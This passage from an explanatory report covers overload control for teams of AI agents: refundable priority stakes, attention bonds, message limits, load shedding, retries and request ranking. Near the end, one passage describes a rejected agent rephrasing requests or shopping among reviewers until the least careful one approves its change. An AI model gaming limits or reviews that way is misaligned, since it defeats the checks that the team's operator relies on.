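| 25% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 42% | 5% |
| 75% | 73% | 28% |

In this much traffic, requests stop at any agent that reads messages in order of arrival. If a share f of agents can pass a request on, and a request needs h steps, about f^h of requests should succeed. Successful requests took 3.7 steps on average when every agent used stakes. If only half the agents use stakes, the predicted success rate is 0.5^3.7, or 8%. If three quarters do, it is 34%. The simulated rates were slightly lower in both cases.

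Sorting messages into folders did badly for a different reason: the model often filed genuine requests as junk. Direct searches found 21 to 26% of the agents they would have reached with unlimited reading, and forwarded searches found only 4 to 10%. Much of this loss remained even without unwanted traffic. Teams should therefore favor short routes. If six coders write directly to the reviewer, each request has to get past one filter instead of the three it would face if it first went through a lead and a security agent.

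These results come from one provider's models on two simulated tasks, scheduling meetings and forming groups. The agents also never changed their rules in response to what they received, though a real team might do so after its first few lost requests.

### How a refundable stake works

A stake is useful only if it is scarce. Money is awkward within a team that serves one user, since the same person would pay the deposit and receive it. The user could instead give each coder two priority credits. When a coder attaches one to an urgent review request, the software holds the credit and moves the message ahead of those without one. The coder gets the credit back once the reviewer reads and answers the request, even if the answer is no, but loses it if the request expires first. Each coder can have at most two urgent requests open at a time, so it has to choose which requests to prioritize.

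This sorting uses none of the reviewer's tokens, but it measures only what a sender is willing to risk. Sreedhar and colleagues tested what happens when unwanted senders also post stakes. Those senders gained no priority when they posted half the required stake. When they posted the full stake, the queue went back to order of arrival, and when they posted double, the recipient read none of the genuine requests. Stakes worked well in the large simulations because only genuine requests carried them.

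The refund rule also has weaknesses. A sender gets its deposit back as soon as the recipient politely declines, so it loses nothing by wasting the recipient's time with an irrelevant request. But if the recipient is too busy to read a request, the sender loses its deposit even if the request was good. If the recipient kept those lost deposits, it would earn most from the requests it neglected.

### Earlier attempts to price attention

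*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed discouraging junk mail by requiring the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle is based on the message, the time and the address, and the sender attaches the solution. The recipient's software discards the message if the solution is wrong. The puzzle has to be much harder to solve than to check, for example taking ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Finding a square root modulo a large prime number has this property, because checking the answer takes a single multiplication. Ten seconds hardly matters for one letter, but a mailing to 1,000 people would take almost three hours of computing. Each recipient could also keep a list of frequent correspondents who could skip the puzzle.

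Requiring senders to do work for each message fails if honest and dishonest senders can do similar amounts. *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. To make spam unprofitable, a puzzle would have to limit each machine to 2,000 emails a day, or 43 seconds per email. But spammers also use hijacked computers. If they controlled a million of them, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 emails a day, or almost six minutes per email. Because legitimate email comes in bursts, these limits, checked hour by hour, would have hindered 5 to 13% of ordinary users at a large British internet provider. Agents have the same problem. A coder rushing to meet a deadline can look just like someone flooding others with messages, and an attacker who has taken over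 someone else's agent uses that person's tokens.

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed that senders put up money instead of wasting computing. Under their attention bond, the recipient sets a deposit that any unknown sender must pay, then keeps or returns it after reading the message. The sender usually knows best whether its message is worthwhile, and the deposit gives it a reason not to send one that isn't. If it expects to lose a deposit φ with probability p, it writes only when the message is worth more to it than the cost of sending plus pφ.

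In their model, a bond can do better than even a perfect spam filter. Suppose a message is worth 5 to its sender but leaves its reader worse off by 2. A perfect filter blocks it, although together they would gain 3. If the sender pays the reader 3, the sender still gains 2 and the reader gains 1. Requests between agents are often like this, because a review can help the coder far more than it burdens the reviewer.

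However, the reader has an incentive to charge too much. Suppose the value of messages to their senders, after the cost of sending, is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the average message costs the reader 2. If the reader always keeps a payment b, a share (10 − b)/10 of senders will write, and the reader will gain an average of b − 2 per message. The reader's total gain is largest at b = 6, when 40% of senders write, but the combined gain of the reader and senders is largest at b = 2, when 80% write. Loder and colleagues give several reasons why a reader might return deposits anyway, such as building a reputation that attracts good senders or expecting to write to the same people later. These reasons apply more to agents that work together for weeks than to strangers that meet once.

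*Markets for Attention* (Sunder, Cronin and colleagues, 2002) offers a little evidence about how people respond to such prices, from two laboratory experiments that charged postage for email. Senders became more selective and sent fewer messages, but recipients did not treat the postage as a sign that a message was important. An agent's inbox could avoid this problem, because software can sort messages by stake every time.

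Practical objections have been harder to answer. In *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine warned that criminals would issue fake bonds or trick people into writing to them to keep the deposits. A two-dollar bond would also shut out people for whom that is a large part of a week's spending money. He argued that reputation systems would fight spam more directly if there were reliable proof of who sent a message. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, raised the problem of hijacked computers again. Most of these objections matter less within a single team, because the operator can identify every agent and issue the credits itself. They all apply between companies, where a fixed stake also favours the agent with the richest owner.

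### Shorter messages and fewer of them

A recipient can also save tokens by limiting message length. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested when this loses information. One agent held a table of yes-or-no service decisions for 16 or 64 error codes, and another knew which code to look up. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the first agent sent as many entries as would fit, the team was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the second agent named the code first, the reply needed only one entry, and the team was right every time.

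The shortage came from the format as much as from the limit. Once the software packed the table into a compact code, all of it fitted within 64 tokens, and asking first no longer had an advantage. Even when the whole table fitted, the model could misread it. With a table of 1,024 entries, which fitted within 256 tokens, the model reading it was right in only 22 of 25 cases and needed a reasoning allowance eight times as large to get all 25. Asking first also helps only if the agent asks properly. A smaller model, Gemma, left the code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than when the table holder sent what it could.

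Short messages can also leave out information the recipient needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the specifications of the delivered product. When each agent reported only how likely it thought a match was, the combined estimates were right in 44 of 60 cases. When they passed on the specifications, the model that read them was right in all 60. A subject line like "probably safe to merge" also gives a reviewer an estimate without the facts behind it, and the names of the changed files would be more useful.

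*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested message limits with more realistic material. Teams of agents answered questions about legal documents, with the relevant facts spread among the agents. On 53 problems with GPT-5.5, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens lifted the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 tokens didn't help further. Letting agents read more of what the others had written didn't consistently help either, although the researchers tested this on only one of the two sets of documents. A recipient that wants to save tokens should therefore reduce the number of messages it reads before it cuts each one to a sentence.

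Some messages make the recipient's decisions worse. In 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave some team members documents that contained none of the decisive facts. All members then wrote to the agent that made the final decision, and the team succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted the messages from members without decisive facts and reran only the final decision, success rose to 68.9%. The test doesn't show whether the deleted text was misleading or merely long. The researchers also knew who held the decisive facts, while a recipient with a full inbox usually has to guess from the sender's role and the first line of the message.

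## Limiting accepted work and slowing senders down

An agent that opens the right messages can still accept more work than it can finish. Engineers who run large websites have faced the same problem for decades, and they call their remedies overload control. Some limit how much work a server (a program that answers requests from other programs) accepts, and others make the senders slow down. Most can run in the ordinary software around an agent, without using the model's tokens.

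### Limits on the queue

A bounded queue has a maximum length, and the software rejects new requests while it is full. Suppose four requests can wait behind the one the reviewer is working on. If 15 requests arrive each hour before a deadline, the earlier queueing model predicts that the software will reject about four of them. Coders whose requests are accepted will get their reviews after 17 minutes on average. Without a limit, the delay would keep growing. On normal days, with 9 requests an hour, the software will still reject about 7% because requests sometimes arrive in bunches. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, recommends short queues for steady traffic but allows longer ones for bursts. The reviewer should probably have room for one request from each of the six coders.

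The software can limit how long requests wait as well as the queue's length. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* says that Amazon's services discard requests that have waited too long, and that some would ideally serve the newest request first. This makes sense for web pages, because a person who has waited ten seconds has often reloaded the page and no longer wants the first answer. But a coder usually still needs its review an hour later, so the reviewer's software should drop an old request only when the coder has replaced or withdrawn the change.

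### Quotas for each sender

One busy coder can fill a bounded queue. A common way to prevent this is the token bucket, which *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) describes along with its alternatives. Each sender receives permits at a fixed rate, can keep up to a maximum number, and uses one per request. (Engineers call the permits tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes.) If every coder receives a permit each half hour and can keep up to two, the team can send 12 requests an hour over the long run, which matches the reviewer's capacity. A coder with two saved permits can send two finished changes at once, but has to wait before sending a third.

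Strict quotas waste capacity when only one coder is busy, since the reviewer sits idle while that coder waits for a permit. Google's *Handling Overload*, another chapter of the handbook, describes a looser scheme in which a service has 10,000 processors but the limits for its four largest customers add up to 13,000, on the assumption that they won't all reach their limits at once. That assumption is weaker for six coders with the same deadline. The chapter also warns against measuring load by the number of requests, because two requests can need very different amounts of computing. A quota in minutes of review time would be fairer than one that treats a two-line fix and a new payment system as equal.

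### Rejecting work cheaply

Both methods are forms of load shedding, which means deliberately rejecting some work to finish the rest. Yanacek judges load shedding by goodput, the number of requests a server answers correctly and soon enough for the sender to use the answer. An overloaded server that accepts everything may work at full speed but answer every request too late, leaving its goodput near zero. With good load shedding, goodput levels off near the server's capacity as more requests arrive.

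Rejection has to be cheap for this to work. Suppose the reviewer's model must spend 30 seconds reading each request before it can decline it. If n requests arrive in an hour and it completes a of them, then

5a + 0.5(n − a) = 60

At 15 requests an hour, the reviewer still completes 11.7 of them. At 60 it completes 6.7, and at 120 it spends the whole hour declining requests. Google describes servers that similarly spend most of their computing time rejecting requests. The reviewer's software should therefore reject what it can without calling the model, for example when the queue is full or the sender has used up its quota.

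A server can also do less work per request, which engineers call graceful degradation. A search engine, for example, might search only part of its data. When requests surge, the reviewer could read only the changes to login and payment code and rely on automatic tests for the rest. It should tell the coders that it did so, so they don't mistake the shortened review for a full one. Google warns that rarely used code often doesn't work, so a team should test its emergency procedure before it needs it.

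*Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed measurements. It describes DAGOR, a system that had protected the Chinese messaging app WeChat for more than five years and covered over 3,000 services on more than 20,000 machines. DAGOR treats a server as overloaded when requests wait in its queue for more than 20 milliseconds on average. In a test on a service that could handle about 750 requests a second, load shedding began at 750 when it was triggered by queue time, but at 630 when it was triggered by total response time, which wasted capacity. Response time includes waiting for other services, so it can rise even when the server itself isn't overloaded. Likewise, a reviewing agent may be slow only because it is waiting for a test agent.

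Random load shedding works badly when a task needs several requests to succeed. If a server receives twice as many requests as it can handle and rejects half at random, a task that needs two of them succeeds only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Half of the work the server accepts then goes into tasks that fail. DAGOR gives every request in a task the same priority, based on the type of action and the user, so a server that accepts the first request will probably accept the second. With two requests per task, its success rate was around 50% higher than that of two established methods and close to the theoretical maximum. With one request per task, all the methods did about equally well. Zhou and colleagues tested their own system on artificial traffic, but the arithmetic behind the advantage applies generally. If the reviewer and a security agent must both approve each change, and each independently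 turns away half of them, only a quarter of the changes get both approvals, compared with half if both agents accept the same ones.

### Deadlines that travel with a request

A recipient needs a deadline so it can discard work that is no longer useful. Google recommends setting one deadline at the start and passing it down the chain. If the first server allows 30 seconds and uses 7 before calling a second, the second gets 23 seconds. If the second uses 4 before calling a third, the third gets 19. A server that sets a new deadline can keep others busy on a task that its own sender has already abandoned.

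Suppose a coder needs approval by 17:00 and the reviewer asks a test agent for help at 16:50. The reviewer should include the 17:00 deadline in its request. A test agent with a 15-minute queue can then decline at once, and the reviewer still has ten minutes to find another way. Yanacek points out that computers' clocks differ slightly, which makes clock times awkward for servers that answer in milliseconds. For reviews that take minutes, a clock time is safer than a duration, because "within 20 minutes" becomes ambiguous if the message sits unread for 15. Coders should also cancel review requests they no longer need.

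### Backpressure and throttling

A rejection saves more work if the sender then slows down. Backpressure is any signal from an overloaded recipient that makes senders slow down. Web servers, for example, reply with status code 429, "too many requests", and can include a time after which the sender may try again. The reviewer's software could reply, "Queue full; please resend after 14:20." If it is turning away three coders, it should give each a different time so that they don't all resend at once. DAGOR attaches its current priority threshold to every reply, so senders can drop requests that don't meet it before sending them.

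Senders can also limit themselves. A circuit breaker is software on the sender's side that stops all requests to a recipient after several failures in a row. After a pause, it lets one test request through. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes. Otherwise, the pause starts again. A coder with a circuit breaker might stop after three rejections, wait 20 minutes, and send a single request.

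A circuit breaker is either open or closed, while the throttling rule in Google's handbook reduces traffic gradually. Each sender counts the requests it wanted to make in the last two minutes and how many the server accepted. It then drops each new request itself with probability

p = max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

With 100 requests, 40 accepts and K = 2, p is (100 − 80)/101, or about 20%. The sender drops about 20 requests and sends 80, of which the server accepts 40 and rejects 40. With K = 1.1, p would be 55%, and the server would reject only about one request for every ten it accepts. Google usually prefers K = 2 because the additional attempts let senders detect sooner that the server has recovered. The 1 in the denominator keeps p below 100%, so a few requests always get through to test the server. Envoy's *Admission Control* documents a version of the rule that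 lets operators set how aggressively it drops requests.

Google acknowledges that the rule may not suit senders that make requests infrequently. A coder that asks for one or two reviews an hour learns nothing from a two-minute history. The six coders could pool their records over a longer period, but it would be simpler for the reviewer's software to publish its queue length for every coder to check before sending a request.

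### How retries multiply

Senders often retry failed requests. This helps when the failure came from a brief fault, but it makes an overload worse. In an example from Google, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100, an excess of only 1%. Senders retry the 100 failed requests a second later, on top of the next 10,100, so 200 fail, then 300, and so on.

Retries multiply when requests pass through several layers. Suppose a lead asks a coder for a finished change, the coder asks the reviewer for approval, and the reviewer asks a test agent to run the tests. If the test agent is overloaded and the other three each try up to four times, it can receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests for a single change. Agents may add an unplanned layer of retries, since the software that delivers a message can retry automatically before the model sees an error and decides to try again. Google's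 rule is that only the layer directly above the overloaded server should retry. If its retries fail, that layer replies "overloaded; don't retry" to the layer above, and the higher layers don't retry.

Retry budgets limit the damage further. Google allows three attempts per request, which alone could still triple the traffic to a server that rejects almost everything. A second limit caps retries at 10% of a sender's requests, which keeps traffic to about 1.1 times what it would be without retries.

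Senders can also space out their retries with exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failure. NVIDIA's *Request Rejection*, which documents software for running language models, gives sample code that waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds, plus a random delay of up to a second each time. This random delay, called jitter, stops senders that failed together from retrying together. Vercel's *Exponential backoff* reports that restarts without it slowed recovery from a Google Cloud outage in June 2025. Recovery took about 2 hours 40 minutes in one region and around 40 minutes elsewhere.

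A sender using backoff responds only to its own failures, regardless of how busy the other senders are. Farkiani and colleagues tested an alternative in which each sender raises its rate after a success and halves it after a rejection. With five senders and 800 requests in five minutes, this caused 70.3% fewer rejections than backoff but took 13.2% longer to finish everything. When the senders also shared reports of their traffic and rejections, rejections fell by 97.3% and the total time rose by 19.8%. A rejection by software takes almost no resources, so coders might then prefer to finish sooner, but a rejection that takes the reviewer's model 30 seconds is worth avoiding.

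### Overload that outlasts its cause

An overload can continue after its original cause has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. A trigger, such as a burst of requests, pushes a busy system over its limit, and the system's response creates enough extra work to keep it there.

After a four-hour rush at 15 requests an hour, the reviewer has about an hour's backlog. Suppose that coders resend any request that goes unanswered for 30 minutes, and that the reviewer does each duplicate from scratch. The coders then return to 9 changes an hour, a rate the reviewer handled easily before the rush. But each change now produces at least two requests, so at least 18 arrive each hour and the reviewer completes 12. The backlog grows by at least six requests an hour, so the wait stays above 30 minutes and the coders keep resending.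 If the reviewer could recognise a duplicate in 30 seconds, 9 reviews and 9 duplicates would take 49.5 minutes of each hour and the backlog would shrink.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) identifies 22 such failures at 11 organisations from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. They included at least 4 of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The most common duration was 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted over three days. In more than 55% of cases, engineers recovered by deliberately reducing the load. Companies publish reports mainly about serious outages, so these figures are weak evidence of how often smaller systems get stuck.

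Huang and colleagues also found failures in which the extra work reduced a system's capacity instead of adding requests. At Twitter, for example, overloaded servers spent more time clearing unused data from memory, which left less time for requests. An agent could get stuck similarly if unanswered messages filled its context and made each review slower. In either case, returning to normal traffic may not be enough for the system to recover. The reviewer's operator might have to empty the queue and ask the coders to resubmit only the changes that still need a review.

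### Scheduling for teams of agents

Agents also compete for the computers that run their models. A task may need dozens of model calls, one after another, and each can wait behind calls from other tasks. *Agentix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a serving system, reports that three kinds of agent program spent 80 to 91% of their time waiting on a heavily loaded server, not counting time spent on tools or people. Ordinary servers take calls in order of arrival, so a short program can wait behind a long call or many calls from a long program.

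Agentix schedules whole programs. It gives priority to the program whose finished calls have used the least computing time in total, so it does not need to know in advance how long a program will be. In an example with four programs, this reduced the total waiting time from 18 units to 12. A scheduler that favoured short calls but ignored which program they came from left it at 18. Across several models and workloads, Agentix completed 4 to 15 times as many programs as the standard server vLLM at the same delay, and 2 to 5 times as many as fully optimised servers.

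Many teams rent their models and cannot change the provider's scheduler. *DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a Stanford course project by Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De, put a shared queue between an organisation's agents and OpenAI's servers. The test had 30 research tasks of 11 calls each. Some calls ran in parallel, and all of those had to finish before the next stage could start. When the number of requests was the tighter limit, agents that each used backoff hit it six times as often as agents with a shared queue.

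The scheduler gave priority to tasks with the fewest unfinished calls, because those were closest to their next stage. Compared with handling tasks in order of arrival, this cut the average time per task by 34 to 35% when requests were scarce and by 18 to 22% when tokens were scarce. The slowest tasks gained much less, and in one of the four tests they took longer. Under OpenAI's real limits, with 200 tasks, the average time improved by 15% when tasks arrived in bursts. When tasks arrived slowly enough to keep the queue short, order of arrival was about 5% faster, so the scheduler is only worth using when a queue builds up.

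A team of agents can fall behind on incoming work even when every agent is kept busy. In *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, Li, Dai and Peng (2025) proved that a broad class of schedulers that never leave capacity idle while work is waiting achieves maximum output on a single model server. They also found cases where such schedulers don't achieve maximum output in networks of several models that pass work to one another.

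A classic example from queueing theory shows how this can happen. Suppose some changes need a one-minute check by the reviewer and then six minutes with the tester, while others need a one-minute check by the tester and then six minutes with the reviewer. One change of each kind arrives every ten minutes, so each agent has only seven minutes of work in every ten. Both agents give priority to the long second steps. While the tester is busy with those, it leaves waiting the one-minute checks that would send long jobs to the reviewer. When it catches up on the checks, the reviewer gets many long jobs at once and puts off its own checks, so the tester runs out of long jobs. The two agents therefore take turns on the long steps, which need 12 minutes in every ten, and the backlog grows without limit.

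### Where agents differ from servers

Overload control works best when the software can estimate how much work a request will need, which is difficult with agents. Yalcinkaya and colleagues found that prompt length predicted response time poorly. Averages for each type of agent worked better, but one version of their scheduler overestimated token use by about 31% and held back calls that would have fitted within the limit. When tokens were scarce and tasks arrived steadily, the average task took 44% longer than with the simpler scheduler. The number of changed lines could mislead the reviewer in the same way, since two lines of login code may need more thought than 200 lines of documentation. Amazon limits the size of unpredictable requests, for example by returning long lists one page at a time. Similarly, the reviewer could accept a large change in parts.

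Agents also waste more than web servers do when they drop half-finished work. A web server that abandons a request may lose a few milliseconds of computing, but a reviewer that stops after four minutes has used most of the tokens and may have to read the code again later. Yanacek advises services to finish what they have started, even under overload. Agents therefore have a strong reason to decide whether to accept a request before starting work, and to interrupt a review only when its result has become useless.

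Websites can also tolerate losing some requests for good, while a release may need every one of its reviews. If 15 changes an hour all need approval and the reviewer can handle 12, a quota only determines which coders wait. The operator has to add a reviewer, drop some features or move the deadline. Load shedding can even hide the shortage. Yanacek describes services that keep processor use well below the limit by rejecting requests, and so never trigger the automatic system that would add servers. The reviewer's software should report how many requests it rejects, because the length of a bounded queue won't show total demand.

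Finally, a rejected agent can rephrase its request, present it as a new task or ask another agent. When WeChat's engineers tied priorities to login sessions, users similarly discovered that they could get past an overload by logging out and in again, which made the overload worse. The engineers then tied priorities to user accounts instead. Limits on agents should likewise count requests by sender and task, regardless of wording. Trying another server is harmless when the servers are identical, and Google relies on this to spread the load. But a coding agent that tries one reviewer after another could end up with approval from the least careful one.

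## Ranking the requests that are accepted

Several proper requests can still be waiting after the software has turned away the excess. The recipient has to decide which to handle first, and whether each one is worth handling at all. Helping pays for the team when

time saved for the requester and the agents waiting on it > time the recipient spends + delay to the recipient's own task

Suppose a coder would need 30 minutes to work out why a test fails, and two other coders are waiting for its change. The reviewer knows the answer and can explain it in five minutes. If it does, all three coders finish 25 minutes sooner, which saves 75 minutes in total, and the user gets the weekly summary of test coverage five minutes later. If the coder could have found the answer in six minutes and nobody was waiting, the same help would save one minute but still take five minutes of the reviewer's time and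 delay the summary by five minutes.

The length of a delay is only a rough measure of how much it matters. An idle agent uses no tokens, so its waiting matters only if it holds up something the user wants, and delaying a release by ten minutes can be worse than delaying a weekly summary by an hour. To rank requests, the reviewer needs an estimate of how much each minute of delay matters to the user.

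### Cost of delay divided by handling time

Suppose three requests are waiting. The team loses 4 units for every minute until A is finished, and A takes 10 minutes to handle. For B, the loss is 1 unit a minute and the handling time is 2 minutes. For C, the loss is 0.2 units a minute and the handling time is 5 minutes, but C arrived first and its sender marked it urgent. Dividing the loss per minute by the handling time gives 0.4 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.04 for C, so the reviewer should handle B first, then A, then C.

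| Order | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 12 × 4 = 48 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 17 × 0.2 = 3.4 | 53.4 |
| A, B, C | 10 × 4 = 40 | 12 × 1 = 12 | 17 × 0.2 = 3.4 | 55.4 |
| C, A, B (arrival) | 15 × 4 = 60 | 17 × 1 = 17 | 5 × 0.2 = 1 | 78 |

Engineers call this the cμ rule, where c is the penalty per minute of waiting and μ is one divided by the average handling time. Comparing two neighbours in the queue shows why it works. Putting A first makes B wait 10 extra minutes, for a penalty of 10, while putting B first makes A wait 2 extra minutes, for a penalty of 8. Whenever a request has a lower ratio than the one behind it, swapping the two reduces the total penalty, and no swap can improve a queue already sorted from highest ratio to lowest.

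W. E. Smith proved the result in 1956 for a fixed batch of jobs (Skutella, *Schwiegelshohn's Proof of the Kawaguchi-Kyan Bound*). *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994) credits D. R. Cox and a different Smith, Walter L. Smith, with extending it to jobs that keep arriving at random. The basic rule assumes that one server does all the work, each job's cost grows at a steady rate, jobs don't depend on one another, and switching between them is free.

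The reviewer needs only rough estimates. C's cost would have to be ten times higher for C to tie with A. A and B are close enough that the reviewer might put them in the wrong order, but that mistake would add only 2 units.

Ranking requests doesn't increase how many an agent can handle. In a worked example from the Technion, an Israeli university, two classes of customers arrive at rates of 4 and 3 a minute, and one server can handle 10 a minute. Without priorities, everyone waits 14 seconds on average. If the first class has priority, its average wait falls to 7 seconds and the other's rises to about 23. The average over all customers is still 14 seconds, so giving the first class priority is an improvement only if its time is worth more.

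### Unknown durations and dependent tasks

A reviewer rarely knows how long a review will take, but an average for each kind of change may be enough to rank requests. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a Georgia Tech project report, found that ranking by expected duration is nearly optimal for a batch of jobs shared among several machines. The averages don't have to be known in advance. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) proved that a single server using the averages it has observed so far loses only a fixed amount, however long it runs, compared with one that knew the true averages. The reviewer's software could record how long login changes, documentation and tests have taken and update the ranking as it goes.

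Dependent tasks need a different calculation, because a trivial request can hold up an important one. Suppose D, a three-minute check of a settings file, has a delay penalty of only 0.1 a minute. E, a four-minute payment review with a penalty of 6 a minute, cannot start until D is done. On its own, D has a ratio of 0.03 and would go last. Goemans and Williamson (2000), in *Two-Dimensional Gantt Charts*, treat a set of jobs as a block with a combined penalty and duration. D and E together have a ratio of 6.1/7, or 0.87, so the pair should go ahead of A, B and C.

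With a single chain of tasks, the reviewer can calculate this ratio for the first task, the first two, the first three and so on, and start with the stretch that has the highest ratio. Larger webs of dependencies are much harder to rank, and the chapter by Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues in *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) uses approximations for them. In a team of agents, the main difficulty is usually that the recipient can't see the chain, so a coder that asks for the settings check should mention that the payment review depends on it.

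### Deadlines and long waits

The cost of each further minute of delay often rises the longer a request waits. Van Mieghem accounts for this by replacing the fixed cost per minute with the cost per minute at the request's current age. He proved that this generalised rule comes close to the lowest possible total cost when a system runs near full capacity.

At lighter loads, the generalized cμ rule can do badly with deadlines. The delay cost of a review due at 17:00 may be zero at 16:55 and high at 17:01, so the rule gives the review priority only once it is late. *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a request's expected cost after a further random wait. That wait averages 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the rate at which requests of the same kind arrive, so the cost is taken from further in the future when the server is busier.

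Suppose six deadline reviews arrive each hour, the reviewer can complete 12, and a late review incurs a penalty of 4 a minute. The average wait in the formula is then 10 minutes. Half an hour before its deadline, a review is ranked as if its penalty were 0.2 a minute, because the random wait has a 5% chance of exceeding 30 minutes. Ten minutes before, the figure is 1.5. About 14 minutes before the deadline, the review overtakes an equally long request with a steady penalty of 1 a minute. In simulations, this method beat all the earlier ones the researchers compared it with, though it assumes that the server can interrupt one job for another without overhead.

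If better-ranked work keeps arriving, a low-priority request such as C may wait forever, which engineers call starvation. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits. If the software adds 0.1 to C's cost for every minute in the queue, C ties with a newly arrived A after 18 minutes and with a new B after 23.

Ageing makes sense if delay becomes more harmful the longer a request waits. Van Mieghem takes the common factory practice of expediting old orders as evidence that it does. If delaying C does harm at a constant rate, ageing increases the total harm to the team, but coders can count on an answer eventually. Ageing also can't fix a lasting overload, because when every request is old, the queue drifts back towards order of arrival. The reviewer would then do better to decline C at once than to keep its sender waiting.

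Requests from peers can also leave an agent no time for its own task. Google's *Identifying and Recovering from Overload* describes engineering teams that make no progress on their main projects because urgent issues keep taking priority. Google's reliability teams cap such operational work at 50% of an engineer's time. A coding agent could similarly reserve part of each hour for writing code, whatever its peers ask for.

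### When every request is urgent

Handling C first because it is labeled urgent would raise the total cost from 53.4 to 78. But the coder that sent it would get its answer 12 minutes sooner, and other agents would bear most of the cost. Every coder therefore has a reason to mark its requests urgent, and once they all do, the label carries no information.

Recipients can make this worse by responding only to emergencies. Perlow (1999), in *The Time Famine*, followed a team of software engineers for nine months. The engineers told her they could not get their managers' attention until a problem became a crisis. One engineer asked in September for a $5,000 support line for a program she didn't know. Her managers agreed in December, after she had spent four months solving most of the problems herself. A reviewer that always leaves ordinary requests until last would likewise teach coders to exaggerate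 or to wait until the release is in danger.

A recipient can ask for facts instead of the label "urgent". "The release closes at 17:00 and two coders are waiting for this" is harder to exaggerate, and the recipient can check both claims. The recipient can also limit how often agents mark requests as urgent, for example with the priority credits described earlier.

The reviewer could also discount labels by how often they are right. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) studies a queue in which a model predicts each job's class, sometimes wrongly. Its rule weights the harm from delay by the model's error rates. If delay does 4 units of harm a minute for 30% of the requests a coder marks urgent, and 0.2 for the rest, the reviewer would count each one as 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.34. The method suits coders less well than a classifier with stable error rates, because coders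 may change how they label requests once they learn how the reviewer scores them.

### Emergency triage

In hospitals, a nurse assigns each patient's priority rather than relying on the patient's own label. Many American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. The nurse first identifies patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention, and these are level 1. Patients who are in a high-risk situation, newly confused or in severe distress are level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the patient will need, such as blood tests or scans. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2.

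The lower triage levels go against the cμ rule because they rank patients who need more work higher. The number of resources a patient needs is treated as a sign of how ill they are. Many hospitals have a separate fast track so that quick cases don't wait behind long ones. A reviewer could do the same by setting aside a few minutes each hour for two-line fixes.

Even trained nurses using a standard scale make many mistakes. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals and estimated that nurses assigned the wrong level in about a third. Nurses using the index identified only 66% of critically ill patients. Under-triage means giving a patient too low a priority, and over-triage means giving one too high a priority.

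*The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* covered 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness. The index under-triaged 1.3% and over-triaged 65.5%, while a scale designed for such patients under-triaged 4.1% and over-triaged 25.5%. The study was too small to show whether the rise in under-triage was real. It also judged each decision by where the patient ended up, so someone with chest pain who later went home counted as over-triaged, even if treating the case as urgent was sensible at the time.

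The low under-triage rate doesn't contradict the 66%, because most patients aren't critically ill. A scale can miss many of the critically ill and still under-triage only a small share of all patients. A reviewer should also track how many of the truly urgent changes it ranked too low. It can tolerate a fair amount of over-triage if doing an ordinary review early wastes a few minutes and doing a security fix late does much more harm.

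Triage also has to be quick. In the smaller study, triage took 2.4 minutes on average, which is short compared with hospital treatment but about half as long as a five-minute review. An agent should probably ask only two or three fixed questions, covering the deadline, the agents waiting and any harm to users.

### Criticality classes

Large computer services have to rank requests too quickly for anyone to assess them individually. Google labels each request with one of four criticality classes. The last column of the table gives possible equivalents for the coding team.

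| Class | Meaning at Google | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical plus | Failure would have serious effects that users see | A fix for a payment fault that is affecting customers |
| Critical (the default) | Users would notice a failure, but it may be less serious | A change due in today's release |
| Sheddable plus | Work that can try again minutes or hours later | An update to the documentation |
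| Sheddable | Work that can often fail in part and sometimes fail completely | An opinion on a naming style |

An overloaded server rejects requests in the lowest classes first. When a customer has used up its quota, the server rejects its requests in a given class only if it is already rejecting all of that customer's requests in lower classes. Operators can also set a separate quota for each class, which limits how much work any customer can label critical. Google considered adding more classes but found four enough for almost every service.

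A request can be urgent without being critical. Suggestions shown while someone types a search must arrive almost immediately to be useful, but a busy service can drop them. A coder's question about which of two file names to use may be worth answering only within a minute, but a busy reviewer can leave it unanswered.

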